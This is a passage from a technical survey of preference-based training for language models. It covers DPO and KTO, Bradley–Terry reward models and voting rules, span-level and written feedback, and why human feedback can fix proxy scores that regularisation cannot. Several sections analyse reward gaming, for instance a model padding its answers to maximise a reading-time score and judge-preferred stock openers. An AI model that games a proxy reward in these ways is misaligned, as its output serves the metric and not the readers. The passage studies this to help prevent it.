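Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in the material it was trained on. Its score does fall by 32 points on news, but all three methods score within two points of one another there. For this model, DPO improved results greatly on familiar material with almost no loss elsewhere.

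Changing the data made a larger difference. Karouzos and colleagues had a stronger model write summaries of news articles and labeled these as better than the original summaries. A model trained with DPO on these pairs won 78.5% of comparisons on news. However, about 10% of its summaries opened with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human-written ones. The model judge did not penalize this.

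Researchers have also proposed many variants of the DPO loss. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 of them on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training each five times. One variant, ORPO, which doesn't use the starting policy, scored 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for plain DPO. Even that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of variants. The test covered only one small model and one kind of problem, so it isn't conclusive, but it gives little reason to expect much improvement from changing the loss alone.

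### Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

All these methods need two answers to the same prompt, but a chatbot user usually sees one answer and may press a button to rate it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

The name comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain amounts of money. In their account, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, they feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and each further dollar matters less. KTO applies this to an answer's log-ratio, r = ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z is the KL divergence between the current and the starting policy. The losses are

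good answer: λ₊ · ( 1 − σ( β(r − z) ) )

bad answer: λ₋ · ( 1 − σ( β(z − r) ) )

where the developer sets the weights λ₊ and λ₋.

Suppose again that the policy starts with A and B at 50% each, and that one user labeled A good and another labeled B bad. With β and both weights at 1, each loss starts at 0.5. If training moves the policy to 90% A, r for A rises to 0.59, but z also rises to 0.37, so A's loss falls only to 0.45. For B, r falls to −1.61 and the loss falls to 0.12. The rise in the reference point z limits how much training can reduce the loss by crudely making one good answer more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this pushes the model to learn what makes the answer good.

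Computing z exactly would require many new samples, so KTO estimates it. It pairs each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt and averages the log-ratios. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero instead.

KTO and DPO also treat surprising data differently. Suppose an answer labeled good has an r five points below the reference point, so the label conflicts strongly with the policy. With β at 1, KTO gives that example a gradient weight of 0.007, compared with 0.25 for an example at the reference point. DPO gives a pair that the policy misranks by five points a weight of 0.99, close to the maximum. KTO's small weight is useful when the label is a mistake, but it also means that a policy trained with KTO may never learn from hard examples that are labeled correctly.

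Prospect theory is best known for the finding that people weight losses more heavily than gains, but this plays little role in KTO. Kahneman and Tversky's median participant weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, while KTO weights good and bad examples equally by default. The best results came when the good examples together had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With ten thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, for instance, the weight on each good example (λ₊) should be 10 to 15 times the weight on each bad one (λ₋). Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad examples more weight where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic answers.

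In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still did better than DPO when trained on only 10% of the good examples. Another test used only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The resulting KTO model won 63% of comparisons against reference answers, and the DPO model won 60%, a difference within the margin of error.

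Ethayarajh and colleagues derived most of these labels from existing comparisons by labeling every winner good and every loser bad, which they call a naive assumption. The loser of a close comparison may be an excellent answer. The experiments show that KTO can learn from labels without pairs, but they do not test it on the complaints of real users, who press a feedback button unasked and for very different reasons.

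*ToolRec* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It describes a phone assistant that suggests queries and learns from whether users click them, because collecting pairs from users is "highly impractical". A missing click is weak evidence of a bad suggestion, so the developers changed KTO's weights. They calculate one weight from the user's behavior and another from the system's estimate of how useful the suggestion is, then use the larger if the user clicked the suggestion and the smaller if the user ignored it.

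Comparisons of KTO with other methods in 2026 had mixed results. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on judgments about cybercrime prompts and tested them on prompts about violence. One model gave safe answers 76% of the time after KTO and 58% after DPO. But on the summaries, KTO's win rate fell by 38 points from Reddit to news, more than DPO's did. A later method, binary classifier optimisation, trains the policy so that its log-ratios separate responses rated thumbs-up from those rated thumbs-down. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), it keeps learning from the examples on which KTO's signal fades, and its loss is provably never lower than DPO's, so reducing it also limits DPO's loss.

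KTO or one of its successors is the obvious choice for developers who have only single labels. For developers who have pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO if the preferences are consistent and KTO if they are noisy or contradictory.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave the zero point of the score arbitrary for each prompt. If the reward model gives a recipe 3 points and a poem 1 point, the recipe is not necessarily better, because adding 10 points to every poem would fit the same comparisons equally well. Such a shift does not change which policy is best at choosing among answers to one prompt, but it matters when a developer wants to use the score to find the prompts on which the model does badly, or to decide whether an answer is good enough to show.

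For the same reason, a comparison cannot show that both answers are bad, as with the vegan choosing between two cheese recipes. A thumbs-down on each can, but *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. One rater may approve any edible dish and another only a perfect one. Comparisons do not depend on how strict each rater is, so the two kinds of judgment can supplement each other.

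Comparisons also do not record how strongly a rater prefers one answer. The Bradley–Terry model estimates this from how consistently raters choose the same answer, so a 73% majority means a gap of one point and an 88% majority means two. This is reasonable if raters make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal in value. Without such an assumption, the choices only rank the answers. But careful raters would always prefer a recipe without a spelling mistake to the same recipe with one, and edible mushrooms to poisonous ones. Both majorities are 100%, so the comparisons give no basis for training the reward model to treat the poison as worse than the spelling mistake.

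Comparisons that record only which answer is better, and not by how much, can lead training in the wrong direction. For example, an update might remove a spelling mistake from 60 answers in 100 and add dangerous advice to the other 40. The updated model would win 60% of comparisons with the old one.

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly, and more data of the same kind would not help. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) assumes unlimited comparisons from raters who never make a mistake, so any remaining shortfall must come from the form of the data. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) instead measures strength of preference by asking people how much they would pay for the better answer. Earlier attempts estimated it from a reward model that was itself trained on ordinary comparisons. One drawback of using payment is that a rich rater may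 offer more than a poor one for the same improvement.

### Pooling raters who want different things

So far, one set of scores could explain all the choices, but no single set fits both a vegan and a cheese lover judging the same recipes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or understanding of the instructions. They proved that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. This rule scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that the model can give any answer any score, and that all pairs are compared equally often.

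Suppose five raters compare three pasta dishes. Three like parmesan best, then tomato, then plain pasta. The other two are vegans who like tomato best, then plain, then parmesan. The table shows how many raters prefer the dish in each row to the dish in each column.

| | Parmesan | Tomato | Plain | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parmesan | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tomato | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
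| Plain | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Parmesan beats each of the other dishes by a majority, but tomato has the highest Borda count. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for tomato, 1.24 for parmesan and 0 for plain. These scores predict that 42% of raters prefer parmesan to tomato, but 60% actually do.

The reason is that, at the best fit, each dish's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the dish with the most actual wins must have the highest score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a short version of this argument.

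Tomato is arguably the right choice here, as the only dish that everyone ranks first or second. But removing the plain pasta, which nobody likes best, changes the result, and parmesan wins 60 to 40. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) extends the theorem to any way of choosing the pairs, where the Borda count covers only the answers the developer samples. The model's learned preferences therefore depend partly on the bad answers in the data. Parmesan also wins if the developer records only the majority's choice for each pair, because a majority prefers it to each of the other dishes.

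Raters can exploit the rule too. If the three cheese lovers falsely rank tomato last, its count drops to 40% and parmesan wins with 60%.

All of this also applies to DPO, because it fits the same Bradley–Terry model. The starting policy also affects the outcome. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, but the starting policy writes B 80% of the time and A 20%. With β at 1, the best policy still writes B 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, it writes A 94% of the time. Such reversals result from the KL penalty, so they also occur in the two-stage method, although Ethayarajh and colleagues present them as a weakness of DPO.

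The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has an enormous range of related outputs, and the model changes as the data comes in.

A majority's weak preference can also conflict with a minority's strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose one point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten points. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so training on them would remove the information. Averaging the values would keep it, but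 Siththaranjan and colleagues note that averaging is also risky, because it gives great influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

When hidden context affects all the answers in the same random way, ranking them by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone, however many there are.

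They also tested the effect on a real dataset, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher on 4% of these prompts, and one trained only on the helpfulness choices did so on 52%. A reward model trained on both sets of choices, with no record of which question each rater had answered, did so on 25%.

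Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where raters' choices conflict. Judging answers by the low end of this range reduced the rate to 13%. Accuracy on the helpfulness choices was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the reward models.

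## Learning from marked, explained and corrected errors

A thumbs-down or a lost comparison counts against a whole answer, even when only two words of it are wrong. Suppose a user asks how to cook dried spaghetti for four people, and a chatbot replies:

> Boil a large pot of salted water. Add 400 grams of dried spaghetti. Cook it for one minute. Drain it and serve.

Only the cooking time is false, but training on a thumbs-down makes all 22 words less likely. Training may still single out the mistake, because phrases such as "salted water" also appear in answers that users like, but this takes many judgments.

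If the rater marks only "one minute" in a model's instructions for cooking spaghetti, training can leave the other 20 words alone. The mark doesn't show what is wrong with the phrase, since the rater might think it is false or merely unnecessary. If the rater also labels it false, the right time could still be longer or shorter. An explanation that the spaghetti will still be hard after one minute rules out shorter times, and a correction to "ten minutes" gives the right time.

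An explanation is useful even alongside a correction. A model trained only on the change from "one" to "ten" could learn that all pasta takes ten minutes, when fresh pasta takes about three. An explanation that dried pasta needs longer also indicates that the correction applies to dried pasta.

Raters who notice the same error often mark it differently. One may mark "one minute" and another the whole sentence, "Cook it for one minute". The second rater marked 100% of the first's words, but the first marked only 40% of the second's (two of five). The F1 score combines these two percentages into one number, here 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), pairs of people marking errors in translations scored at most 0.51, and they agreed less on minor errors than on major ones.

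### Rewards for parts of an answer

One way to deal with inexact marks is to transfer them to larger units, such as sentences. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked errors in a small model's answers to factual questions. They rarely chose the same boundaries but agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error.

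The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds of error. One checked every clause for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and another checked every sentence for false or unverifiable statements. The third scored the whole answer for completeness, because a rater can't mark missing information at a particular place in the answer.

The first two reward models give +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one. Training multiplies these scores by a weight for each kind of error, 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts. In the spaghetti answer, each correct sentence would get 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 points, and the sentence with the cooking time would get 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. An ordinary reward model gives one score after the last word, and the reinforcement learning algorithm must estimate how much each word contributed to it.

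Wu and colleagues reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's writing more by rewarding each sentence than by giving a single reward for the finished text. After each sentence, an automatic detector measured the toxicity of the text so far, and the reward was the amount by which the new sentence had lowered it. These rewards add up to the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end, so their total differs only by a constant from a single reward based on the finished text. The toxicity of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged across prompts, was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with a single reward and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence.

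The same annotators also compared pairs of answers to the factual questions, and the researchers trained a second model on these ordinary preferences. On 200 test questions, the model with segment rewards made fewer factual errors than the preference-trained one. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, it won 61 times, lost 49 times and tied the rest, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

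Specific questions also seem to make a reward model's task easier. The completeness model correctly identified the more complete of two answers 71% of the time, while the ordinary reward model correctly identified the preferred answer 57% of the time.

However, someone has to decide how much each kind of error matters. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter. As scored by the reward models, the share of clauses without relevance errors rose from 43% to 64%, but the share of sentences without factual errors fell from 86% to 76%. When they removed the relevance model, the language model copied long stretches of its source passages into its answers.

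### Marked passages and stepwise rewrites

Marks can also produce training pairs without a reward model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had a model rewrite the passages that people disliked, then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions.

The questions were deliberately demanding and concerned Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each question. In a pilot study, three annotators explained in their own words what they liked and disliked, and the researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as that it was false, too wordy or generic.

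Four new annotators then highlighted passages, ticked the reasons that applied and chose the better answer in each pair. The resulting dataset covers 277 answers, with 145 liked and 1,303 disliked passages, an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. The annotators ticked an average of 3.8 reasons for each marked passage.

Llama next rewrote each answer from left to right, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Suppose an annotator marks "one minute" in the spaghetti answer as false and "Drain it and serve" as generic. The first rewrite changes the time to ten minutes, and the second also suggests a sauce. This gives two training pairs, one of the original and the first rewrite, and one of the first and second rewrites. The later version is the preferred one in each pair.

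CH-Wang and colleagues trained copies of the model on different data to find out which part of the procedure helped. Four people made 263 comparisons between the models' answers to 40 new questions, and a model judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 questions. The table shows the results as Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
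|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites, to imitate | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of single steps | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All single steps | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on all the steps was 169 points ahead of the one trained on ordinary choices, which means it would win about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for this lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points, because there were so few human comparisons. The model judge's ratings give a clearer lead of 207 to 291 points.

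The individual steps contributed little. Training on all of them was only 22 points better than training on just the original and the final rewrite, and the difference was not statistically significant. Training on a sample of about a fifth of the steps worked almost as well as training on all of them. Imitating the final rewrites alone did not help, so the improvement seems to depend on the contrast with the faulty version.

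Such similar pairs can cause problems in training. The original spaghetti answer and its first rewrite differ in only two words, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower the probability of the text they share. When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on the stepwise pairs, the model's output sometimes degenerated completely. They obtained the results in the table with a related method designed for pairs that differ only slightly. They also note that an intermediate version may be inconsistent in style or purpose, and therefore worse than the version before it.

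The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the differences in marking are not real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault and an annotator might well accept someone else's marks. This is plausible, but they did not ask the annotators to review one another's marks.

### Comments, sketches and edits by designers

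A web page can be hard to criticise in words alone, because the critic has to describe which part they mean. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 professional designers at Apple to judge pages that a language model had written as code. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each of four tasks: choosing the better of two pages, typing comments about one page, drawing boxes on a page with a comment for each box, and editing a page in design software.

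A language model then revised the pages according to the comments and sketches, and the researchers paired each revised or edited page with its original. To check these pairs, six of the researchers chose the better page in each without knowing which one the designer's feedback favored.

| Task | Judgments | Average time | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% |
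| Commenting | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% |
| Sketching | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% |
| Editing | 64 | 207 seconds | 76.1% |

For choices between two pages, agreement was no better than chance. The choices were hard because an automatic filter had already removed the obviously bad pages. Agreement on these choices also depends on shared taste, whereas designers can agree on an edited page simply because the edit visibly improved it. The figures therefore show that editing produces clearer training pairs, but not that designers have more consistent opinions when they edit.

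Sketches probably did better than comments because each box marked where the revising model should make the change. Comments attached to boxes were also about half as long as typed comments and tended to be more specific, such as "make this text larger". Typed comments were more often general complaints about a page's organisation, which the model had to work out how to fix.

The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used each one to train a version of the code model. In 405 blind comparisons, the version trained on sketches did best, and the one trained on edits also beat the original. Training on comments or choices made no difference or made the pages slightly worse, even though there were almost six times as many choices as sketches.

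The reward model trained on the 181 sketches also improved two other code models. Judges preferred pages from the better of the two to pages from GPT-5, then a leading commercial model. The reward model started from an existing model for scoring screenshots and also trained on pairs which that model had labeled, so it did not learn from the sketches alone. The judges were again six members of the research team, and outside designers might have chosen differently.

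### Learning from written critiques

A rater can also explain a fault in a sentence or two without marking anything. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much of the critique they keep, from the full text down to a single number.

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called imitation learning from language feedback. A model writes an answer, a person explains what is wrong with it, and a second model uses the explanation to rewrite it. A filter removes bad rewrites, and the first model then learns to produce the remaining ones from the original question alone. After training on the spaghetti question, it should give the right cooking time without seeing the explanation.

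They tested the method on short programming tasks with a 6-billion-parameter model. One faulty program added up every number in a list instead of every other number, and the critique explained how to skip the unwanted ones. The filter kept only programs that passed automatic tests. After training on 78 rewritten programs, the model solved 36% of 100 new tasks at the first attempt.

The untrained model solved 26% of the tasks. Training on the benchmark's own solutions lowered that to 22%, while the critiques raised it to 36%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewrites were easier to learn from because they resembled what the model already wrote. Training on repairs written by people gave 33%, but on a test of 100 tasks, the difference from 36% is too small to show clearly which works better.

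Summaries have no automatic tests, so the researchers had a language model judge whether each rewritten summary followed the critique. With up to 5,000 critiques, the method did at least as well as training on summaries written by people.

Reinforcement learning can use critiques too, but a model may only learn to follow them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that rewarding both a first attempt and its revision improved first attempts barely more than training without critiques did. They therefore trained the model to give the revised answer on its first attempt.

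This required a change to GRPO, which normally measures each reward against the group's average. Suppose a critique helps the model get 95% of its revisions correct. In a group of eight, all the revisions will be correct 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time. When that happens, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts. If 20% of those were correct, each correct revision counts as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and training continues until the first attempts are also correct.

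They also tested training the model to predict the critiques, which gives it something to learn from even when every answer is wrong. The table shows the scores for first attempts without a critique. The puzzles involve working out who is lying. A model judge scored the stories from 1 to 10.

| Training | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.20 |
| Correctness or quality score only | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.83 |
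| Imitating revised answers | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.80 |
| Predicting critiques | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.40 |

When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, imitating the revisions worked less well on both the puzzles and the mathematics. However, the critiques came from a model about 29 times as large as the one being trained, so part of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. The experiments do not show how well critiques from people would work.

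Another approach puts the judgment into the model's input. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) labeled each of a model's outputs with one of five phrases, from "Lowest Toxicity" to "Maximum Toxicity", and trained the model to produce each output when given its label. They could then ask for harmless text by putting "Lowest Toxicity" before a new prompt. This reduced toxicity more than an earlier method that used meaningless symbols for the five levels.

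In the same study, training on longer, free-form comments that GPT-3.5 wrote about summaries brought no improvement, possibly because GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) nevertheless develops this approach for free-form feedback, training the model first on a fixed set of answers and then on new ones.

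### When a model applies a remark too widely

People who critique one answer rarely say which other answers the critique applies to. If a model responds to the spaghetti correction by telling people to boil fresh ravioli for ten minutes, it has overgeneralised. *RLVF* gives the example of a user who doesn't want emojis in emails to a boss but may still want them elsewhere.

The remedy in *RLVF* uses GPT-4 to write practice questions, some that a correction applies to and some that it doesn't. For the spaghetti correction, a relevant question might be how long to boil dried linguine. A question about fresh ravioli looks similar, but the correction should not apply to it. The method also includes unrelated questions from an existing collection, such as when the Haitian Revolution began.

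For each relevant question, the model first answers normally and then revises its answer to follow the remark. DPO trains it to prefer the revision. For the other questions, the model trains on its own original answers, which discourages it from changing them:

loss = DPO loss on relevant questions + λ₁ · imitation loss on unrelated questions + λ₂ · imitation loss on similar-looking questions

The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ to control how strongly training protects the original answers.

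The researchers tested the method with 100 remarks, half written by them and half by GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the results for most remarks. In the table, a higher score is better for relevant questions, and a lower one is better for the rest.

| Method | Following the remark where relevant | Change in other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but the model first considers relevance | 0.40 | 0.25 |
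| DPO on relevant questions only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Imitation on all three kinds of question | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Combined method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Only the combined method followed the remarks well without changing many other answers. With it, the researchers could also train on two remarks separately and add the parameter changes together with almost no loss, though they tried this on only ten pairs. The method depends on GPT-4 correctly guessing the scope of each remark. It's unclear, for example, whether "cook it longer" applies to all pasta, and the model would be trained on a wrong guess.

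### The cost of detail

Detailed feedback takes little extra time when people have to read a long text anyway. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, choosing between two answers took 419 seconds on average, and choosing while also marking passages and giving reasons took 455 seconds, 9% more. In Wu and colleagues' factual-question experiment, marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question, while writing an answer from scratch took about fifteen.

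Pages and pictures are quicker to compare, so detailed feedback on them takes relatively longer. The designers needed about six times as long to make a sketch as to make a choice, but the choices were so noisy that their speed was no advantage. Written critiques of code were slow and expensive, at 27 minutes and $23 per program, though this included writing a repair.

More detailed feedback can also make a reward model worse. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim et al., 2024) used about 5,000 generated images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. A reward model that predicted these ratings directly was more accurate than one that first predicted qualities such as distortion and realism and then combined them. The direct model would also have been cheaper, since it doesn't need separate labels for each quality. The labels for these qualities came from another AI model, which may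 have judged them badly. In a second experiment, where the researchers knew exactly which qualities determined the overall score, the detailed labels helped.

A theoretical result suggests when developers need detailed labels. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) considers a learner that has to predict K separate quantities and can buy either detailed labels or cheaper ones that combine the quantities in an unknown way. Adding the cheaper labels saves less than 1/K of the budget, even if they cost almost nothing, so with four quantities the saving is below 25%. This limit does not apply to Collins and colleagues' reward model, which only had to predict overall satisfaction, but it matters to a developer who wants to know which kind of error to fix.

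Annotators may not need to mark every fault. CH-Wang and colleagues' smaller sample averaged only one rewrite step per answer and did nearly as well as the full set. They suggest that marking a single passage per answer could work, but they did not test how much time this would save, and annotators would still have to read the whole answer.

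## How human feedback differs from regularisation

Human feedback and regularisation can both keep a model from pursuing a flawed proxy score too far. Regularisation does this by limiting how hard the model fits the score, while feedback changes the score itself. Comparisons, marks and critiques all take people's time, whereas a developer can add a regularisation penalty in one line of code.

Which of them helps depends on why the fitted score is wrong. Its error has two parts:

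fitted score − target = (fitted score − score from unlimited data) + (score from unlimited data − target)

The difference in the left-hand brackets arises because the developer has only a limited sample, and overfitting makes it larger. Regularisation and more data can both reduce it. The difference in the right-hand brackets is misspecification, which remains however much data of the same kind the developer collects.

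### A score that rewards padding

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give answers that are worth reading, and uses logged reading time as a proxy. Two features describe each answer: its usefulness and the amount of padding in it. The developer measures both in standard deviations from the average, and they are uncorrelated. A regression on the logs gives

reading score = 1 × usefulness + 0.5 × padding

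Padding gets a positive weight of 0.5 because it takes time to read. Answer A has a usefulness of 1 and average padding, which counts as 0, so it scores 1. Answer B has a usefulness of only 0.8 but a padding of 1, so it scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and ranks higher.

Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, penalises the sum of the squared weights. With features like these, it divides every weight by the same number. If the penalty halves both weights, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.65, so the ranking stays the same.

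More logs don't help either. If reading times also vary by about two minutes for unrelated reasons, such as phone calls, the standard error of each weight is 2/√n minutes after n readings. With 16 readings it is 0.5, so the weight on padding could easily come out as 0 or 1, and regularisation helps by reducing such chance errors. With 10,000 readings it is 0.02, and the estimated weight will almost certainly lie between 0.46 and 0.54. Regularisation then has hardly any overfitting left to prevent, but the score still rewards padding.

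Now the developer shows raters pairs of equally useful answers that differ by one standard deviation in padding. The raters prefer the less padded answer 62% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry model the weight on padding is −ln(0.62/0.38), or about −0.49. If the raters also choose the more useful of two equally padded answers 73% of the time, usefulness keeps its weight of 1. A still scores 1, but B now scores 0.8 − 0.49 = 0.31.

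A hundred comparisons would narrow the 62% only to between about 52% and 72%, which puts the weight between about −0.1 and −0.9. This rough estimate still has the right sign, whereas the precise estimate from 10,000 readings had the wrong sign.

Other penalties can change the ranking, but only by luck. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, subtracts the same amount from each and stops at zero. Subtracting 0.5 leaves usefulness with 0.5 and padding with 0, so A wins. If the logs had produced a larger weight for padding than for usefulness, the same penalty would have removed usefulness instead. Ridge regression can even increase the relative weight of padding when the features are correlated. If useful answers tend to be padded, with a correlation of 0.5, the penalty that previously halved the weights now gives usefulness 0.53 and padding 0.37.

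The wrong sign matters even more once a model trains on the score. Suppose training can raise usefulness by at most 1, because the model's knowledge is limited, and can add up to 2 units of padding. The table shows where training ends, assuming the raters' score is the target. The penalty in the middle row is proportional to the squared distance from the starting point, with its strength chosen to give the best result.

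| Training | Usefulness | Padding | Reading score | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reading score | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| Maximise reading score, with the best penalty | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| Maximise raters' score | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty prevents most of the damage, but no setting gets above 0.76, because a weaker penalty would allow more padding and a stronger one would limit usefulness. Training on the raters' score doesn't require this trade-off.

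### Overfitting and Goodhart's law

Not everyone distinguishes so sharply between overfitting and misspecification. In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, Sohl-Dickstein (2022) argues that overfitting is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

An engineer who wants an image classifier to do well on new pictures has to train it on other pictures, a proxy dataset. Accuracy is awkward to optimise directly, so the engineer also has to replace it with a smoother measure of error, a proxy objective. At first, doing better on these proxies improves performance on new pictures. Then performance levels off, and eventually it often gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law and compares it to schools that neglect useful skills to raise test scores.

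If the two problems are alike, remedies for overfitting should work elsewhere too. Sohl-Dickstein suggests penalties, random noise, early stopping, and much smaller or much larger models. For example, a small charge for every email would act as a penalty on spam.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also treats overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law. The measure here is a model's average performance on a sample, and the goal is its expected performance on all the cases it might meet.

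The analogy holds well for early stopping. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues trained policies in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They chose a target reward at random and blended it with another random reward to make a proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the target reward rose and then fell as they optimised the policy harder for the proxy.

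Their geometric explanation also fits the padding example. At first, training on the reading score increases both usefulness and padding, and the raters' score rises to 0.76. Once usefulness reaches its limit, only padding can raise the reading score, so every further gain lowers the raters' score.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that a stopping rule can prevent this fall. The rule treats the weights of the proxy and the target as two arrows and requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between them. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. For the reading score and the raters' score, the angle is about 53° and the threshold is 0.89. The reading score gains 1.12 per unit of distance at first. Once usefulness reaches its limit, the gain drops to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so training stops at that point.

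The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it stops as soon as performance on any target within the angle θ might start to fall, even if performance on the real target would still have improved. Stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the simulated world.

The rule also depends on knowing θ. A developer who believed reading time was within 20° of the target would set the threshold at 0.38, and training would continue through all the padding. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with an expensive but reliable check on the target, such as expert judgment. So this form of regularisation may itself need human judgments to set its strength.

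Early stopping limits ordinary overfitting without human judgments of the model's errors. The developer holds back some data and stops training when the error on that data begins to rise. This fails for the reading score because the held-back data also consists of reading times, so a model that predicts them well passes the check whether or not readers wanted the padding.

Larger samples also fix overfitting but not misspecification. The same is often true of larger models, which Sohl-Dickstein notes work surprisingly well against overfitting. A larger model that maximises reading time may find better ways to pad its text. Sohl-Dickstein similarly calls it a terrible idea to make institutions blindly better at pursuing the wrong goals.

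Much of the disagreement is therefore about terminology. The first remedy Sohl-Dickstein lists is bringing the proxy closer to the desired outcome, which human feedback does. Using one name for both problems is reasonable as long as the developer identifies which one is present before choosing a remedy.

### Why simplicity does not reveal what people want

A more ambitious kind of regularisation would keep the behavioural data on how people read, click and leave, but look for the simplest explanation of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the simplest explanation need not include what people really want.

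One way to model a person is to split them into a reward function, R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes the person's habits, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R).

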